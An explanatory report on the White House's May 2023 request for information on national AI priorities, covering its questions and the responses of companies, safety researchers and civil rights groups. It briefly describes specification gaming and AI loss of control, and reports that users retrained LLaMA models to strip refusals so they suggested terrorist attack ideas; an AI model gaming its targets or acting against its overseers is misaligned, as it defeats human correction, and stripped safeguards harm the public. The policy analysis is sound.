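# The May 2023 White House Request for Information on National AI Priorities

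## What the White House asked, and why

On 23 May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public 29 questions about artificial intelligence, with answers due by 7 July. The notice was a request for information (RFI), which US agencies use to gather outside views when they have no rule to propose. OSTP, which Congress set up in 1976, advises the president on science and technology. It wanted the answers for a National AI Strategy, then in preparation, meant to help the country gain the benefits of AI and limit its risks. The official text, *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), spans three pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI, and the request matters today mainly because the answers may have influenced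 that order.

### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT late in 2022, and its success set off a race. Google announced a chatbot of its own, Baidu was working on one in China, and Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine (Semafor, *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*). GPT-4, a more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Hunton, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2023). According to the White House (2023) readout, Biden dropped by to tell them that they had to make their products safe before releasing them.

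According to the White House readout, officials also urged the four companies to act in line with two nonbinding documents that recur throughout the request. The first, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was published by OSTP in October 2022. It sets out five principles for automated systems: they should be safe and effective, not discriminate, respect people's data privacy, come with notice and an explanation, and leave a human alternative. The second, the AI Risk Management Framework, is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on finding and managing AI risks. Congress had commissioned it as a voluntary framework, according to ML Strategies' *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and NIST released it in January 2023.

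Twelve days after the White House meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records that Senator Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. Altman proposed a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", a requirement that models pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, and independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and argued that existing regulators had authority in their own fields. When Senator Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, she agreed.

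The request came out a week later. A White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023), announced it together with an updated plan for federal AI research, the first update since 2019, and a Department of Education report on AI in teaching. The research plan kept eight earlier strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration. The Education report made seven recommendations, the first being that schools keep a "human in the loop" when they use AI (Inside Tech Media, 2023). On the same day, the White House heard from call-centre, trucking, warehouse, health-care and gig workers about employers who use software to monitor and manage them.

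### What a request for information can and cannot do

To make a binding regulation, a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments on it, and explain the final version. Courts can strike down the rule if the agency does not answer significant objections, so commenters have some leverage.

An agency that issues an RFI has not proposed any text that a court could later review. It need not reply to commenters, explain why it set a suggestion aside, or act at all. OSTP promised to "consider each comment", including personal stories, but did not promise to publish a summary or a response. It told commenters that answering was voluntary and at their own expense. It also stated, in standard procurement language, that the government could not form a contract by accepting a response as an offer.

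The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had issued a similar request that April. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA asked how outsiders could audit and assess AI systems. It also committed to "draft and issue a report" based on the comments, which readers can check against the comments themselves. OSTP offered only the eventual strategy.

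It was also somewhat unclear who would do the work. OSTP sought the information with its National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created to coordinate federal AI activity. ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy, noted that a federal advisory committee had called that same month for more funding for the office and for its vacancies, including the director's post, to be filled.

### The 29 questions

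OSTP sorted 28 of its questions under five headings and left the last one open.

The first heading, on rights, safety and national security, has eight questions and covers most of what AI developers and safety researchers would later argue about. In question 1, the broadest, OSTP asked what specific measures would ensure that people design, develop and deploy AI in ways that protect rights and safety, and who should develop and implement them. Its examples were standards, regulations, investments and better trust and safety practices. In question 3, it asked whether any form of voluntary or mandatory oversight would help reduce risk, and whether other sectors offered a model. Its examples here were registration, incentives, certification and licensing. In question 7, it asked about the national security risks of AI and ways to mitigate them, without giving examples. This question mirrors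 question 4, on the national security benefits.

NTIA had already asked the public about licensing on 13 April, a month before Altman testified. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report that came out of that exercise, lists "audits or licensing" among the subjects of the April questions. The dates therefore do not support tracing the word "licensing" in question 3 to Altman's testimony the week before the White House request.

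Among the other questions under the heading, question 2 was about applying the Blueprint and the NIST framework to particular systems, such as large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT). Questions 5 and 6 were about using AI for defence, by writing more secure software and finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Answers about attackers using AI had to go under question 7. Question 8 was about AI's effect on the country's climate targets.

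Five questions came under equity and civil rights. In question 12, OSTP asked what further measures would prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as health services, hiring and transport. Such discrimination occurs when an automated system treats people unjustifiably worse because of a trait such as race or sex. In question 13, OSTP asked how the country might update existing laws to deal with unequal effects of AI, and gave the example of generative AI being used to make sexualised content without a person's consent. Four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, had issued a joint statement on 25 April committing to enforce existing laws against discriminatory automated systems, so the useful answers to question 13 were about what those laws did not cover. The other three questions covered AI's potential to increase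 equity, its effects on groups such as minors and people with disabilities, and cooperation with poorer countries.

The White House asked three questions about democracy: how AI might improve dealings between citizens and government; how AI-generated content affects elections, education and the supply of information; and how to equip people to live with these systems.

Seven questions fall under the economic heading. Question 20 covered the harms and trade-offs of using AI across the economy, and how the United States could promote job quality, protect workers and prepare for labour market disruption. Question 23, on ensuring "adequate competition" in the market for advanced AI, is the shortest of the 29. OSTP did not say what would count as adequate, or whether it meant competition among model developers, chip makers or the cloud companies that rent out computing power. The others covered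 the benefits of AI to consumers and the economy, worker productivity, measures to promote growth, workforces abroad, and new jobs.

The last group, on public services, has five questions about the government's own use of AI. OSTP asked in question 26, for instance, how agencies could make sure that the AI they buy comes with protections for people's rights and safety. OSTP used question 29 to invite any other comments.

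Some of the questions repeat others. Questions 1 and 19 share most of their wording, but question 1 is about protecting rights and safety, while question 19 is about growth, competition and jobs. In *KEI Comments in response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), James Love of Knowledge Ecology International remarked on the "large number of questions, many overlapping" and grouped his organisation's answers by heading.

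### What OSTP assumed and what it left out

OSTP assumed that some measures were needed, and in question 1 it asked only which ones and who should take them. It also assumed that the Blueprint and the NIST framework were sound, since in question 2 it asked how to use them, not whether voluntary principles are enough. Its background statement presented reducing risk as the way to "fully harness" the benefits of AI. OSTP did not ask whether there are systems that companies should not build at all, though a person who thought so could say so under question 3 or question 29.

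In TechTarget's *White House seeks public comment on national AI strategy*, Brandon Purcell, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said he expected the request to show how heavy-handed the White House wanted to be. He did not foresee a single overarching AI law in the United States. The questions are weak evidence of how heavy-handed the White House wanted to be, because in questions 1 and 3 OSTP listed options ranging from investment and incentives to mandatory licensing without indicating a preference.

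OSTP said the list covered research and development less fully because other recent requests had dealt with it. It did not explain two other omissions. None of the 29 questions uses the word "privacy", although question 2 brings it in indirectly through the Blueprint, whose five principles include data privacy. Copyright appears only in an instruction to commenters not to send copyrighted material.

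The request also has no direct question about loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. OSTP must have known of the idea, because its director, Arati Prabhakar, chaired the committee that produced a research plan published the same day that discusses such risks. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) names "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" among long-term risks. It also describes specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet its numerical targets without doing the task its designers intended. But the plan treats these risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research, and OSTP had mostly kept research out of the request. Whether or not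 anyone intended it, people worried about loss of control had to fit their case into questions about oversight and national security, or leave it for question 29.

### The rules, and who could be heard without answering

OSTP asked for one response from each person or organisation, of at most ten pages, excluding the cover page and references, in 11-point type or larger. That limit allowed about a third of a page for each question, but OSTP told people that they could choose the questions they cared about. Commenters had to give a name and say what kind of respondent they were. They had to file through the government website regulations.gov by 5 p.m. Eastern time on 7 July, 45 days after the announcement. OSTP would not accept faxes, emails or late responses.

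The White House planned to post every comment in full and asked people to leave out business secrets. The docket, the public file of the notice and comments, was therefore a good record of positions that organisations were willing to defend in public, but a poor way to gather information such as unpublished test results from AI companies.

The docket is also an incomplete record, because OSTP undertook to draw on five other requests as well. OSTP's *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the copy on the White House website, links to all five, and the links show their dates:

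| Earlier request | Issued by | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Public and private uses of biometric technologies | OSTP | October 2021 |
| Update of the national AI research plan | OSTP | February 2022 |
| A shared national research resource for AI | OSTP and the National Science Foundation | May 2022 |
| AI accountability | NTIA | April 2023 |
| Automated surveillance and management of workers | OSTP | May 2023 |

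Anyone who had answered one of these did not need to file again, because OSTP said it would consider the earlier input for the strategy. Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all written to NTIA by its deadline of 12 June, so OSTP had undertaken to consider their views even if they did not respond to its own request. Some commenters filed again anyway. Data & Society's *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023) begins by pointing to the research institute's earlier filings on worker surveillance and AI accountability. A company's absence from the OSTP docket therefore does not show that it stayed silent, and an idea that appears there may have reached the White House months earlier by another route.

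### How many people answered

In the week after the deadline, MeriTalk, a trade publication that covers government technology, reported 491 comments. This is not an official count. The official docket, OSTP-TECH-2023-0007, may show a different total because agencies often keep posting comments after a request closes. It is safest to treat the figure as "about 500".

By comparison, NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments on its accountability request, almost three times as many. NTIA later reported that about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry supplied 48% of that smaller group, advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research bodies 15%. MeriTalk gave no such split for OSTP's docket. Because so many of NTIA's comments came from individuals, its higher total is very weak evidence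 of which request drew more companies, advocacy groups or research institutes.

Both totals are small compared with the response in 2025, when OSTP asked for views on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The White House (2025) reported more than 10,000 comments, about twenty times MeriTalk's figure for 2023.

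## Companies and safety researchers on regulating advanced models

On oversight (question 3), respondents disagreed about what the government should regulate. IBM, Google and the main business groups wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. Several groups of safety and security researchers wanted the government to regulate the most capable models as well, starting before developers finished training them. In other forums, OpenAI and Microsoft took positions closer to the researchers' than to those of the rest of their industry.

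### The case for regulating uses

IBM called its position "precision regulation". In comments quoted by MeriTalk, it urged the administration to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In IBM's Senate testimony that May, Montgomery (2023) had compared AI to a wrench. People can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for desks and airplanes do not depend mainly on the wrench. In written answers to senators, Montgomery (2023) added that rules should target specific harms and fall on whoever is best equipped to address them. According to TechTarget's *White House receives feedback on national AI priorities*, IBM told OSTP that a chatbot that recommends restaurants does not affect society in the same way as a system used for decisions on credit, housing or employment.

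IBM wanted existing regulators to oversee AI because they already know finance, health, transport and consumer protection. A banking regulator, for example, already knows what a bad lending decision looks like. IBM asked the administration to empower "every agency to be an AI agency". But, as Montgomery had conceded in the Senate, these regulators lacked money and legal powers, so IBM's plan depended on Congress supplying both.

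Google also opposed a single AI "super regulator", as MeriTalk reports, and called for full implementation of the NIST framework. Most of its comments were about how to build a federal workforce that understands AI. It asked Congress to fund a national research resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. It also proposed a National AI Security and Competitiveness Council to look for gaps in American AI research and development.

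Google had explained its views on oversight more fully to NTIA in June. It proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which NIST gives technical guidance and the agencies for each sector regulate. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, argued this would suit a technology with such diverse applications. But NIST is not a regulator, so it could advise a bank supervisor or a health agency but could not order a developer to hold back a model whose dangers fell outside every agency's field.

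Four trade groups gave OSTP similar answers:

- In BSA's *Comments on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy’s Request* (2023), the software association supported a law requiring impact assessments for high-risk systems. Developers would document training data and known limitations, while the companies using a system would document its purpose and how they monitor it.
- TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, stressed that existing laws already cover unlawful uses of AI. It called mandatory third-party audits premature because nobody had set standards for qualifying AI auditors.
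- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) preferred voluntary standards. It allowed that developers of higher-risk applications might issue a certification explaining the standards they hold themselves to.
- Business Roundtable (2023), which represents more than 200 chief executives, wanted rules for specific uses and a review of gaps in existing law before the government wrote any new ones.

BSA was therefore asking for binding legislation, unlike the Chamber. TechNet also argued against a proposal for a "six-month ban on AI development", saying this would give foreign competitors time to catch up. The open letter it cited, from the Future of Life Institute, had asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

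The most developed argument for use-based rules came from Nabil (2023), writing for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, the research arm of a taxpayers' lobby. In *Developing a Flexible, Innovation-Focused U.S. Approach to AI Regulation*, he argued that AI, unlike atomic energy or space technology, is used across the whole economy, so its risks depend on the context. He considered even a single sector too broad a category, because an algorithm that optimises the operation of a nuclear plant carries serious risk, while one that looks for scratches on surfaces in the same plant does not. He criticised the European Union's draft AI Act for treating such applications alike, and for putting cheap online language tests under the same requirements as medical diagnostics.

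Nabil also doubted that legislators could list the dangerous uses in advance, since few people in 2018 would have predicted how fast tools like ChatGPT would spread. He preferred the British government's plan, in which existing regulators apply five general principles and a central team watches for new risks. He conceded that regulators might apply the principles inconsistently. For instance, three federal agencies and the states could all regulate an AI investment adviser. His remedies included coordination between agencies and "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

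### The companies building the most capable models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have no known filings in the OSTP docket. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft answered NTIA's earlier request, and Microsoft also published its own proposals.

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other developers can adapt to many tasks. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. To get the licence, it might have to assess the risks before release and adopt strong security. OpenAI said licensing suppliers of computing power could help with enforcement. It left most of the licensing system's design open and wanted sector regulators to keep their role in fields such as medicine and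 employment.

Two days after OSTP announced its request, Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported Microsoft's call for a new agency that would license both powerful models and the data centres that train and run them. On 19 July, Microsoft (2023) said that developers above some threshold should notify the regulator of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test each model before release. Data-centre operators would need to meet security standards and, in sensitive cases, know who their customers were. In September, Smith (2023), the company's president, endorsed a Senate framework that included licensing under an independent oversight body.

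Microsoft also belongs to BSA, whose response to OSTP's first three questions recommends impact assessments but does not mention a licence for advanced models. A trade group's filing is therefore weak evidence of what each member wanted.

Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, also written for NTIA, concentrated on testing. Anthropic called existing evaluations "an incomplete patchwork" and asked the government to fund better ones for risks such as deception and autonomy. Once researchers had established a risk threshold, the government could require every developer to test against it. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted mandatory red teaming, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave, and a confidential government registry of large training runs. Developers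 would register a model's specifications, computing infrastructure, expected completion date and safety plans before training began.

Anthropic's recommendations do not include requiring a licence to train models. It also cautioned that a model may still have a vulnerability when red teamers fail to extract dangerous information from it, which matters for any proposal to make release depend on a test. Building even a multiple-choice test of social bias had taken eight people about six months.

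Commercial interest may explain some of these positions. OpenAI and Microsoft could afford to comply with a licensing regime more easily than a newcomer, while a company that sold AI for routine business tasks would gain from rules that left most tasks unregulated. These interests justify examining the arguments closely but do not show that any of them is wrong.

### What the safety and security researchers proposed

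Four researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit based in Oxford, responded in their own names. Their response, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely harm public safety and global security, such as manipulating people, finding weaknesses in software and developing new biological weapons. The researchers thought the next generation of models was likely enough to have such capabilities that regulation was justified.

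They recommended that the government require frontier developers to:

- assess risks thoroughly, with tests both for dangerous capabilities and for whether people can control the model;
- bring in outside experts to examine the model;
- follow shared guidelines that tie the way they release a model to its assessed risk;
- repeat the assessment if they learn something important about the model after release;
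- meet cybersecurity standards.

Under the release guidelines, a developer's options ranged from releasing a model without restrictions to withholding it until the risks had fallen. In many cases the researchers expected something in between, such as releasing a model that refuses risky instructions. They also warned against equating "democratising AI" with letting anyone download frontier models, because a developer cannot take a model back once people have copies.

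The GovAI researchers were less certain about licensing than OpenAI or Microsoft. They called it promising, but did not know whether the next generation of models would warrant it, and thought their other requirements might be enough. They worried that a badly designed regime could stifle innovation or fail to keep pace with the technology.

Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, went further. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, also written in a personal capacity, they asked Congress to create a regulator for frontier AI that would license the deployment of these models and, ideally, their development. They wanted licensing to start early because a finished model is software that thieves could copy or insiders could leak before a rule limited to release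 would apply.

IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies, but Fist and colleagues argued that if each agency tried to oversee a general-purpose model, they would all end up examining the same company's development process. The GovAI researchers made the related point that a flaw in a base model can spread to every product that other companies build on it. Nabil's nuclear plant example does not address either problem. He was right that the same software can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, which is a good reason to regulate lenders and hospitals differently. Sector regulation is much less useful against criminals who misuse a model, because they will not seek a regulator's approval.

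Still, the two approaches are compatible. Fist and colleagues said a frontier regulator should not come at the expense of agencies overseeing particular uses, so they were proposing an extra layer of regulation, which IBM and Google objected to.

Fist and colleagues also asked Congress to consider whether liability law, which decides who pays for harm, was adequate for opaque and increasingly autonomous systems. Their options included strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that the developer was careless, and a compensation fund paid for by the industry. They wanted the government to buy AI only from frontier companies that met minimum safety standards. The government is a large customer, so companies might adopt the standards widely without a general mandate from Congress.

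The Federation of American Scientists, in *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, likewise wanted to use federal money, by requiring any AI project that received it to follow a risk management framework. Its main proposal was to require a risk assessment before the release of any frontier model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce this under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so no new agency would be needed. But the Federation's legal argument was thin. It said that preventing such practices was "aligned with" reducing AI risks, which leaves open whether the FTC could demand an assessment before a company had treated anyone unfairly.

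### Why they chose training compute

Any rule for frontier models needs a way to tell which models it covers. The GovAI and CNAS researchers both favoured training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The government wants to catch models with dangerous capabilities, but nobody can reliably tell from the plans for a model whether it will have them.
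2. Models generally improve as developers train them with more compute, so compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be.
3. A developer can calculate the compute from its plans. The rule can therefore apply before the model exists and before anyone can steal or release it.
4. Large training runs need large data centres. The government can identify those, and their operators can check what a developer reports.
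5. Very large runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves most developers alone.

Step 1 depends partly on the claim that some abilities emerge suddenly as models grow. Fist and colleagues acknowledged that this is disputed, citing a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that the sudden jumps come from how researchers measure performance. If they are right, capabilities may be easier to forecast than the CNAS researchers feared. That would weaken the case for a proxy, though regulators would still need a working forecasting method to replace it.

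The GovAI researchers gave three further reasons for governing compute. The government can use it to see who is developing advanced AI, steer it towards beneficial projects, and cut it off if a developer breaks the rules. They wanted developers to report training runs above a threshold, perhaps beginning with a voluntary pilot involving OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also wanted know-your-customer checks, modelled on banking rules, for very large purchases of computing power. Fist and colleagues proposed similar checks and estimated that they would affect far less than 1% of cloud customers.

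Fist and colleagues suggested a threshold of about 10<sup>27</sup> bit operations. This unit, borrowed from US export controls, is the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers involved. For a model trained with 16-bit numbers, a common choice, the threshold is about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. They estimated that training a model at this threshold would cost around $100 million, which only a handful of developers could afford.

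Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, used past models to arrive at a similar figure. *Developing a National AI Strategy* (Hammond, 2023) started from Google's PaLM, the largest model of 2022, which took 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Estimates for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were around 10<sup>25</sup>, so he proposed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to cover the next generation. By his estimates, neither his threshold nor the CNAS one would have covered GPT-4.

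Fist and colleagues raised the main objection to a fixed compute threshold: researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, and a developer could reach it while staying well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. They therefore wanted the government to keep adjusting the threshold and to rely on tests of each model as well.

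Their proposals don't make clear which way the compute threshold should move. The government would have to lower it to keep catching the same capability as algorithms improve. Yet in discussing licences, Fist and colleagues suggested slowly raising it as capabilities and safeguards advanced, to avoid burdening smaller companies. Both could make sense, since a regulator might lower the threshold when dangerous models become cheaper to build and raise it when society becomes better at handling them. But someone would then have to judge which change is bigger, which undercuts the supposed appeal of a compute threshold, that it requires little judgement.

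A compute threshold would also fail to detect when someone retrains a model to stop refusing requests, because this takes far less compute than the original training. Fist and colleagues noted that users had taken Meta's LLaMA models, whose trained parameters anyone could obtain, and retrained them on examples with the refusals removed. The researchers confirmed that the resulting models would suggest ideas for terrorist attacks. This kind of retraining can cost as little as a few hundred dollars.

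Microsoft thought a threshold based on capabilities would probably last longer than one based on compute. A capability threshold would still cover dangerous models if better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. But developers can measure a model's capabilities only after at least partly training it. Microsoft also wanted advance notice of large training runs, and to require that notice, the government would still need a measure it could apply before training began. Executive Order 14110 later set a compute threshold.

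### Hammond's plan for a short timeline

Hammond argued that the right strategy depends on the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental work. People who think AGI is distant will tend to focus on discrimination and disinformation. If it is near, he wrote, those concerns "pale in comparison" with preparing for it. He took seriously the possibility that AGI is near, citing Jeff Clune, an adviser at DeepMind, who forecast a 30% chance that by 2030 a system could do more than half of economically valuable human work.

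Hammond wanted developers to register training runs above his threshold with a coordinating agency, which would oversee outside safety audits. The agency could also inspect companies' security, move sensitive research into secure facilities, and make competitors share safety information even where competition law would normally forbid it. It could add criteria for models that are dangerous despite modest compute, such as some used in biology. These powers are much broader than those the GovAI researchers requested. He would have reserved the strictest rules for systems that pose measurable risks to human life or wellbeing, and left ordinary AI largely alone.

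He also opposed cutting Chinese companies off from American cloud services, though he supported controls on exporting advanced chips. He reasoned that if those companies train their models on servers in the United States, the work stays under US jurisdiction and China's cloud industry has fewer customers. The GovAI researchers' know-your-customer checks would complement that policy by having cloud providers look for suspicious activity, such as unusually large data transfers to China.

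Hammond thought the leading companies might need to merge their efforts in a joint research venture, like the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, if AGI came within reach. He hoped this would end the race between them and prevent any one company from gaining a runaway monopoly. It would also concentrate the most advanced work in a single organisation, and he did not explain who would control it.

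## What civil rights, privacy and consumer groups asked for

Most of the civil rights, privacy and consumer groups that responded to OSTP's request wanted the administration to make its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding. They wanted the administration to start with the AI that federal agencies build, buy or pay for, because the president can give agencies orders without waiting for Congress.

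The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU, called on the government to enforce the Blueprint when OSTP published it in October 2022, months before the request, with no exceptions for policing or national security. On 13 June 2023, more than 60 groups wrote to the White House asking it to make the Blueprint binding. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, led that effort and put the same proposals in its filing to OSTP, which nine other organisations signed, including the ACLU and the Communications Workers of America, a union. Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), from a digital rights group that had joined the June letter, repeated the demand, and so did others who cited the letter. The similarity of these filings is therefore stronger evidence of a well-organised campaign than of many groups reaching the same view independently.

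### How advice would become a duty

The Leadership Conference wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and operate, to write the Blueprint into its instructions to them. Congress had already told OMB in 2020 to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, so the administration did not need a new law. Put together, the groups' proposals would work roughly like this:

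1. An agency asks whether it should use AI for the task at all.
2. It consults the people the system would affect, tests for safety, effectiveness and discrimination, and looks for less discriminatory alternatives.
3. It publishes what it finds, tells people when a system affects them, and gives them a way to reach a human being.
4. It keeps testing after launch, and fixes or withdraws a system that fails.
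5. It puts matching conditions into contracts and grants, which extends them to vendors and to state and local programmes.

Most of these steps appear in the ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), a letter it sent to Vice President Harris on 3 August and copied to OSTP's director. By then the White House was openly considering an executive order, and the ACLU wanted the order to cover intelligence agencies too.

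A 2020 executive order already required agencies to list their uses of AI, but the results were poor. Data & Society pointed out that the Justice Department had left out a risk assessment tool in which its own research institute had found racial bias. The Department of Homeland Security had left out the facial recognition in an app used by asylum seekers. Inconsistent definitions were part of the problem. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, NASA had three guidance documents, each with a different definition of AI, and its staff reported whatever they personally thought counted.

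In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), the research and advocacy group EPIC proposed a public portal where each entry would disclose an AI system's purpose, inputs, logic and carbon footprint, along with yearly studies of whether it works. A 2002 law already requires agencies to complete a privacy assessment before they buy or develop technology that handles identifiable information. EPIC argued that the Office of Management and Budget, which writes the guidance for those assessments, could add tests of AI to them. This is a clever approach, but it would miss systems that handle no identifiable information.

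The groups emphasised government purchasing because the sums are large. EPIC noted that the Labor Department had $1.6 billion available to help states modernise their computer systems and prevent identity fraud, and that states spent much of this money on AI. It wanted vendors to supply regular audits and impact assessments, and to meet transparency rules before they received federal money. The government would also have to track its spending better, because the Justice Department had admitted that it had no records of which of its grants had paid for predictive policing software.

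None of these measures would apply to a company that sells nothing to the government and takes no grants. For such companies, the ACLU relied on agencies to enforce existing civil rights law more aggressively, and several groups also asked for legislation. The push for legislation continues. In July 2026, The Leadership Conference (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats to support mandatory bias testing in any comprehensive AI law.

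### The Center for American Progress letter

Shahi and Conner (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, offered the most detailed plan for executive action. They thought the administration should not wait the months it would take to review the comments and write a strategy. More than 100 million people were already using generative AI, and Microsoft had begun offering OpenAI's models to federal agencies through its government cloud service.

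They therefore wanted the president to issue an executive order immediately. It would:

- make the Blueprint binding on agencies' own use of AI, with each agency sending a plan to a new White House Council on AI within 90 days and carrying it out by 2024;
- make agencies and federal contractors assess their AI tools under the NIST framework and publish summaries;
- give every agency 90 days to publish a plan for using its existing legal powers against harms from AI;
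- make agencies analyse how each new regulation would apply to AI.

OSTP would still write the strategy, but by the end of 2023. Shahi and Conner cited a 1949 law on federal purchasing as the basis for the contractor rule, so the rule too could begin without Congress. Conner had proposed the order and the council in April, a month before OSTP asked for comments.

Other parts of the plan needed Congress to act. Shahi and Conner wanted a law that settled who is liable for harm, banned unacceptable uses and required government approval before anyone deployed the riskiest applications. A specialised regulator, either a new agency or an existing one with wider powers, would write and enforce the detailed rules. They advised Congress to spell out those powers, because the Supreme Court had become less willing to let agencies decide major questions under vague laws.

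They also wanted the president to have the technical and legal means to turn off domestic or foreign AI systems that threatened Americans' safety, such as "runaway artificial general intelligence." OSTP and the National Security Council would first work out what the president could already do. Congress might then require developers to build in kill switches, or allow the president to temporarily remove a dangerous system from interstate commerce. Shahi and Conner noted that the government had struggled to act against TikTok, which has a foreign owner, and expected it to be even harder to act against a dangerous American system.

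The letter doesn't specify how dangerous a system would have to be. It suggests a pending bill as a model for checks on the president. The bill provided for quick intervention by Congress and the courts. A shutdown order would work only while somebody controlled the computers running the system, so it could do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

On jobs, Shahi and Conner asked for a national plan that might include guaranteed employment for displaced workers, European-style limits on layoffs, and tax credits for AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. In August they published a revised version, *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (Shahi and Conner, 2023), in which they noted that their organisation had also helped write the Leadership Conference filing, which includes many of the same suggestions about jobs.

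### What each group added

EPIC argued that voluntary frameworks fail because developers collect the profits from new products, while much of the harm falls on other people and is hard to price. It wanted mandatory testing, regular impact assessments, transparency, limits on the use of data, and a ban on systems that fall short of minimum standards. It also highlighted the Blueprint's principle that people should know how and why an automated system reached a decision about them. But its demand that systems be "provably accurate, effective, and unbiased" does not address the difficult choice of how to measure bias, which someone has to make before anyone can prove that a system is unbiased. A lender, for example, often cannot both approve equal shares of two groups and hold them to the same predicted risk of default.

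Data & Society objected to thinking about AI mainly in terms of risk, arguing that some harms are certain, such as the energy that large models consume and the low pay of the workers who label their data. It wanted the government to start from a public goal, such as preventing cancer deaths or helping farms cope with a warmer climate, and to support AI only if it could plausibly help. Public funding, regulation and incentives would then steer companies towards that goal. The institute did not explain how this would work for general-purpose models, which developers build for many uses. It also called for spending on science education and on research into how technology affects society, and for well-paid American jobs in data labelling.

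Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology and communications, worried about market power. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, McPherson and colleagues (2023) warned that a cloud company might refuse to sell computing power to a potential AI competitor unless it received a stake in that competitor. They wanted rules against such discrimination and suggested a "public option", a foundation model that a democratically accountable body would pay for and govern.

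Garcia and colleagues proposed combining existing sector regulators with a central AI regulator. They claimed that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would welcome an expert federal regulator. They were wrong about Google, which told OSTP that it opposed a single AI regulator. The Google statement they cited was only a general call for government policy on AI.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the government to set legal standards for AI and to ban mass facial surveillance, predictive policing, emotion recognition and lethal autonomous weapons, according to its *OSTP RFI*. It wanted developers of foundation models to be legally liable for the models' quality and safety. It also wanted the United States to implement the AI principles it had already endorsed at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to support a binding treaty under negotiation at the Council of Europe.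 CAIDP told other commenters to expect a "reasoned response" to their recommendations, though OSTP had not promised one.

The National Urban League (2023), a civil rights organisation with 92 affiliates, was more hopeful about the technology. It thought AI could help agencies find people who qualify for benefits and enrol them with less paperwork. It asked for Black workers to be involved at every stage of AI development and for public listening sessions outside Washington, with help for participants' childcare and travel costs.

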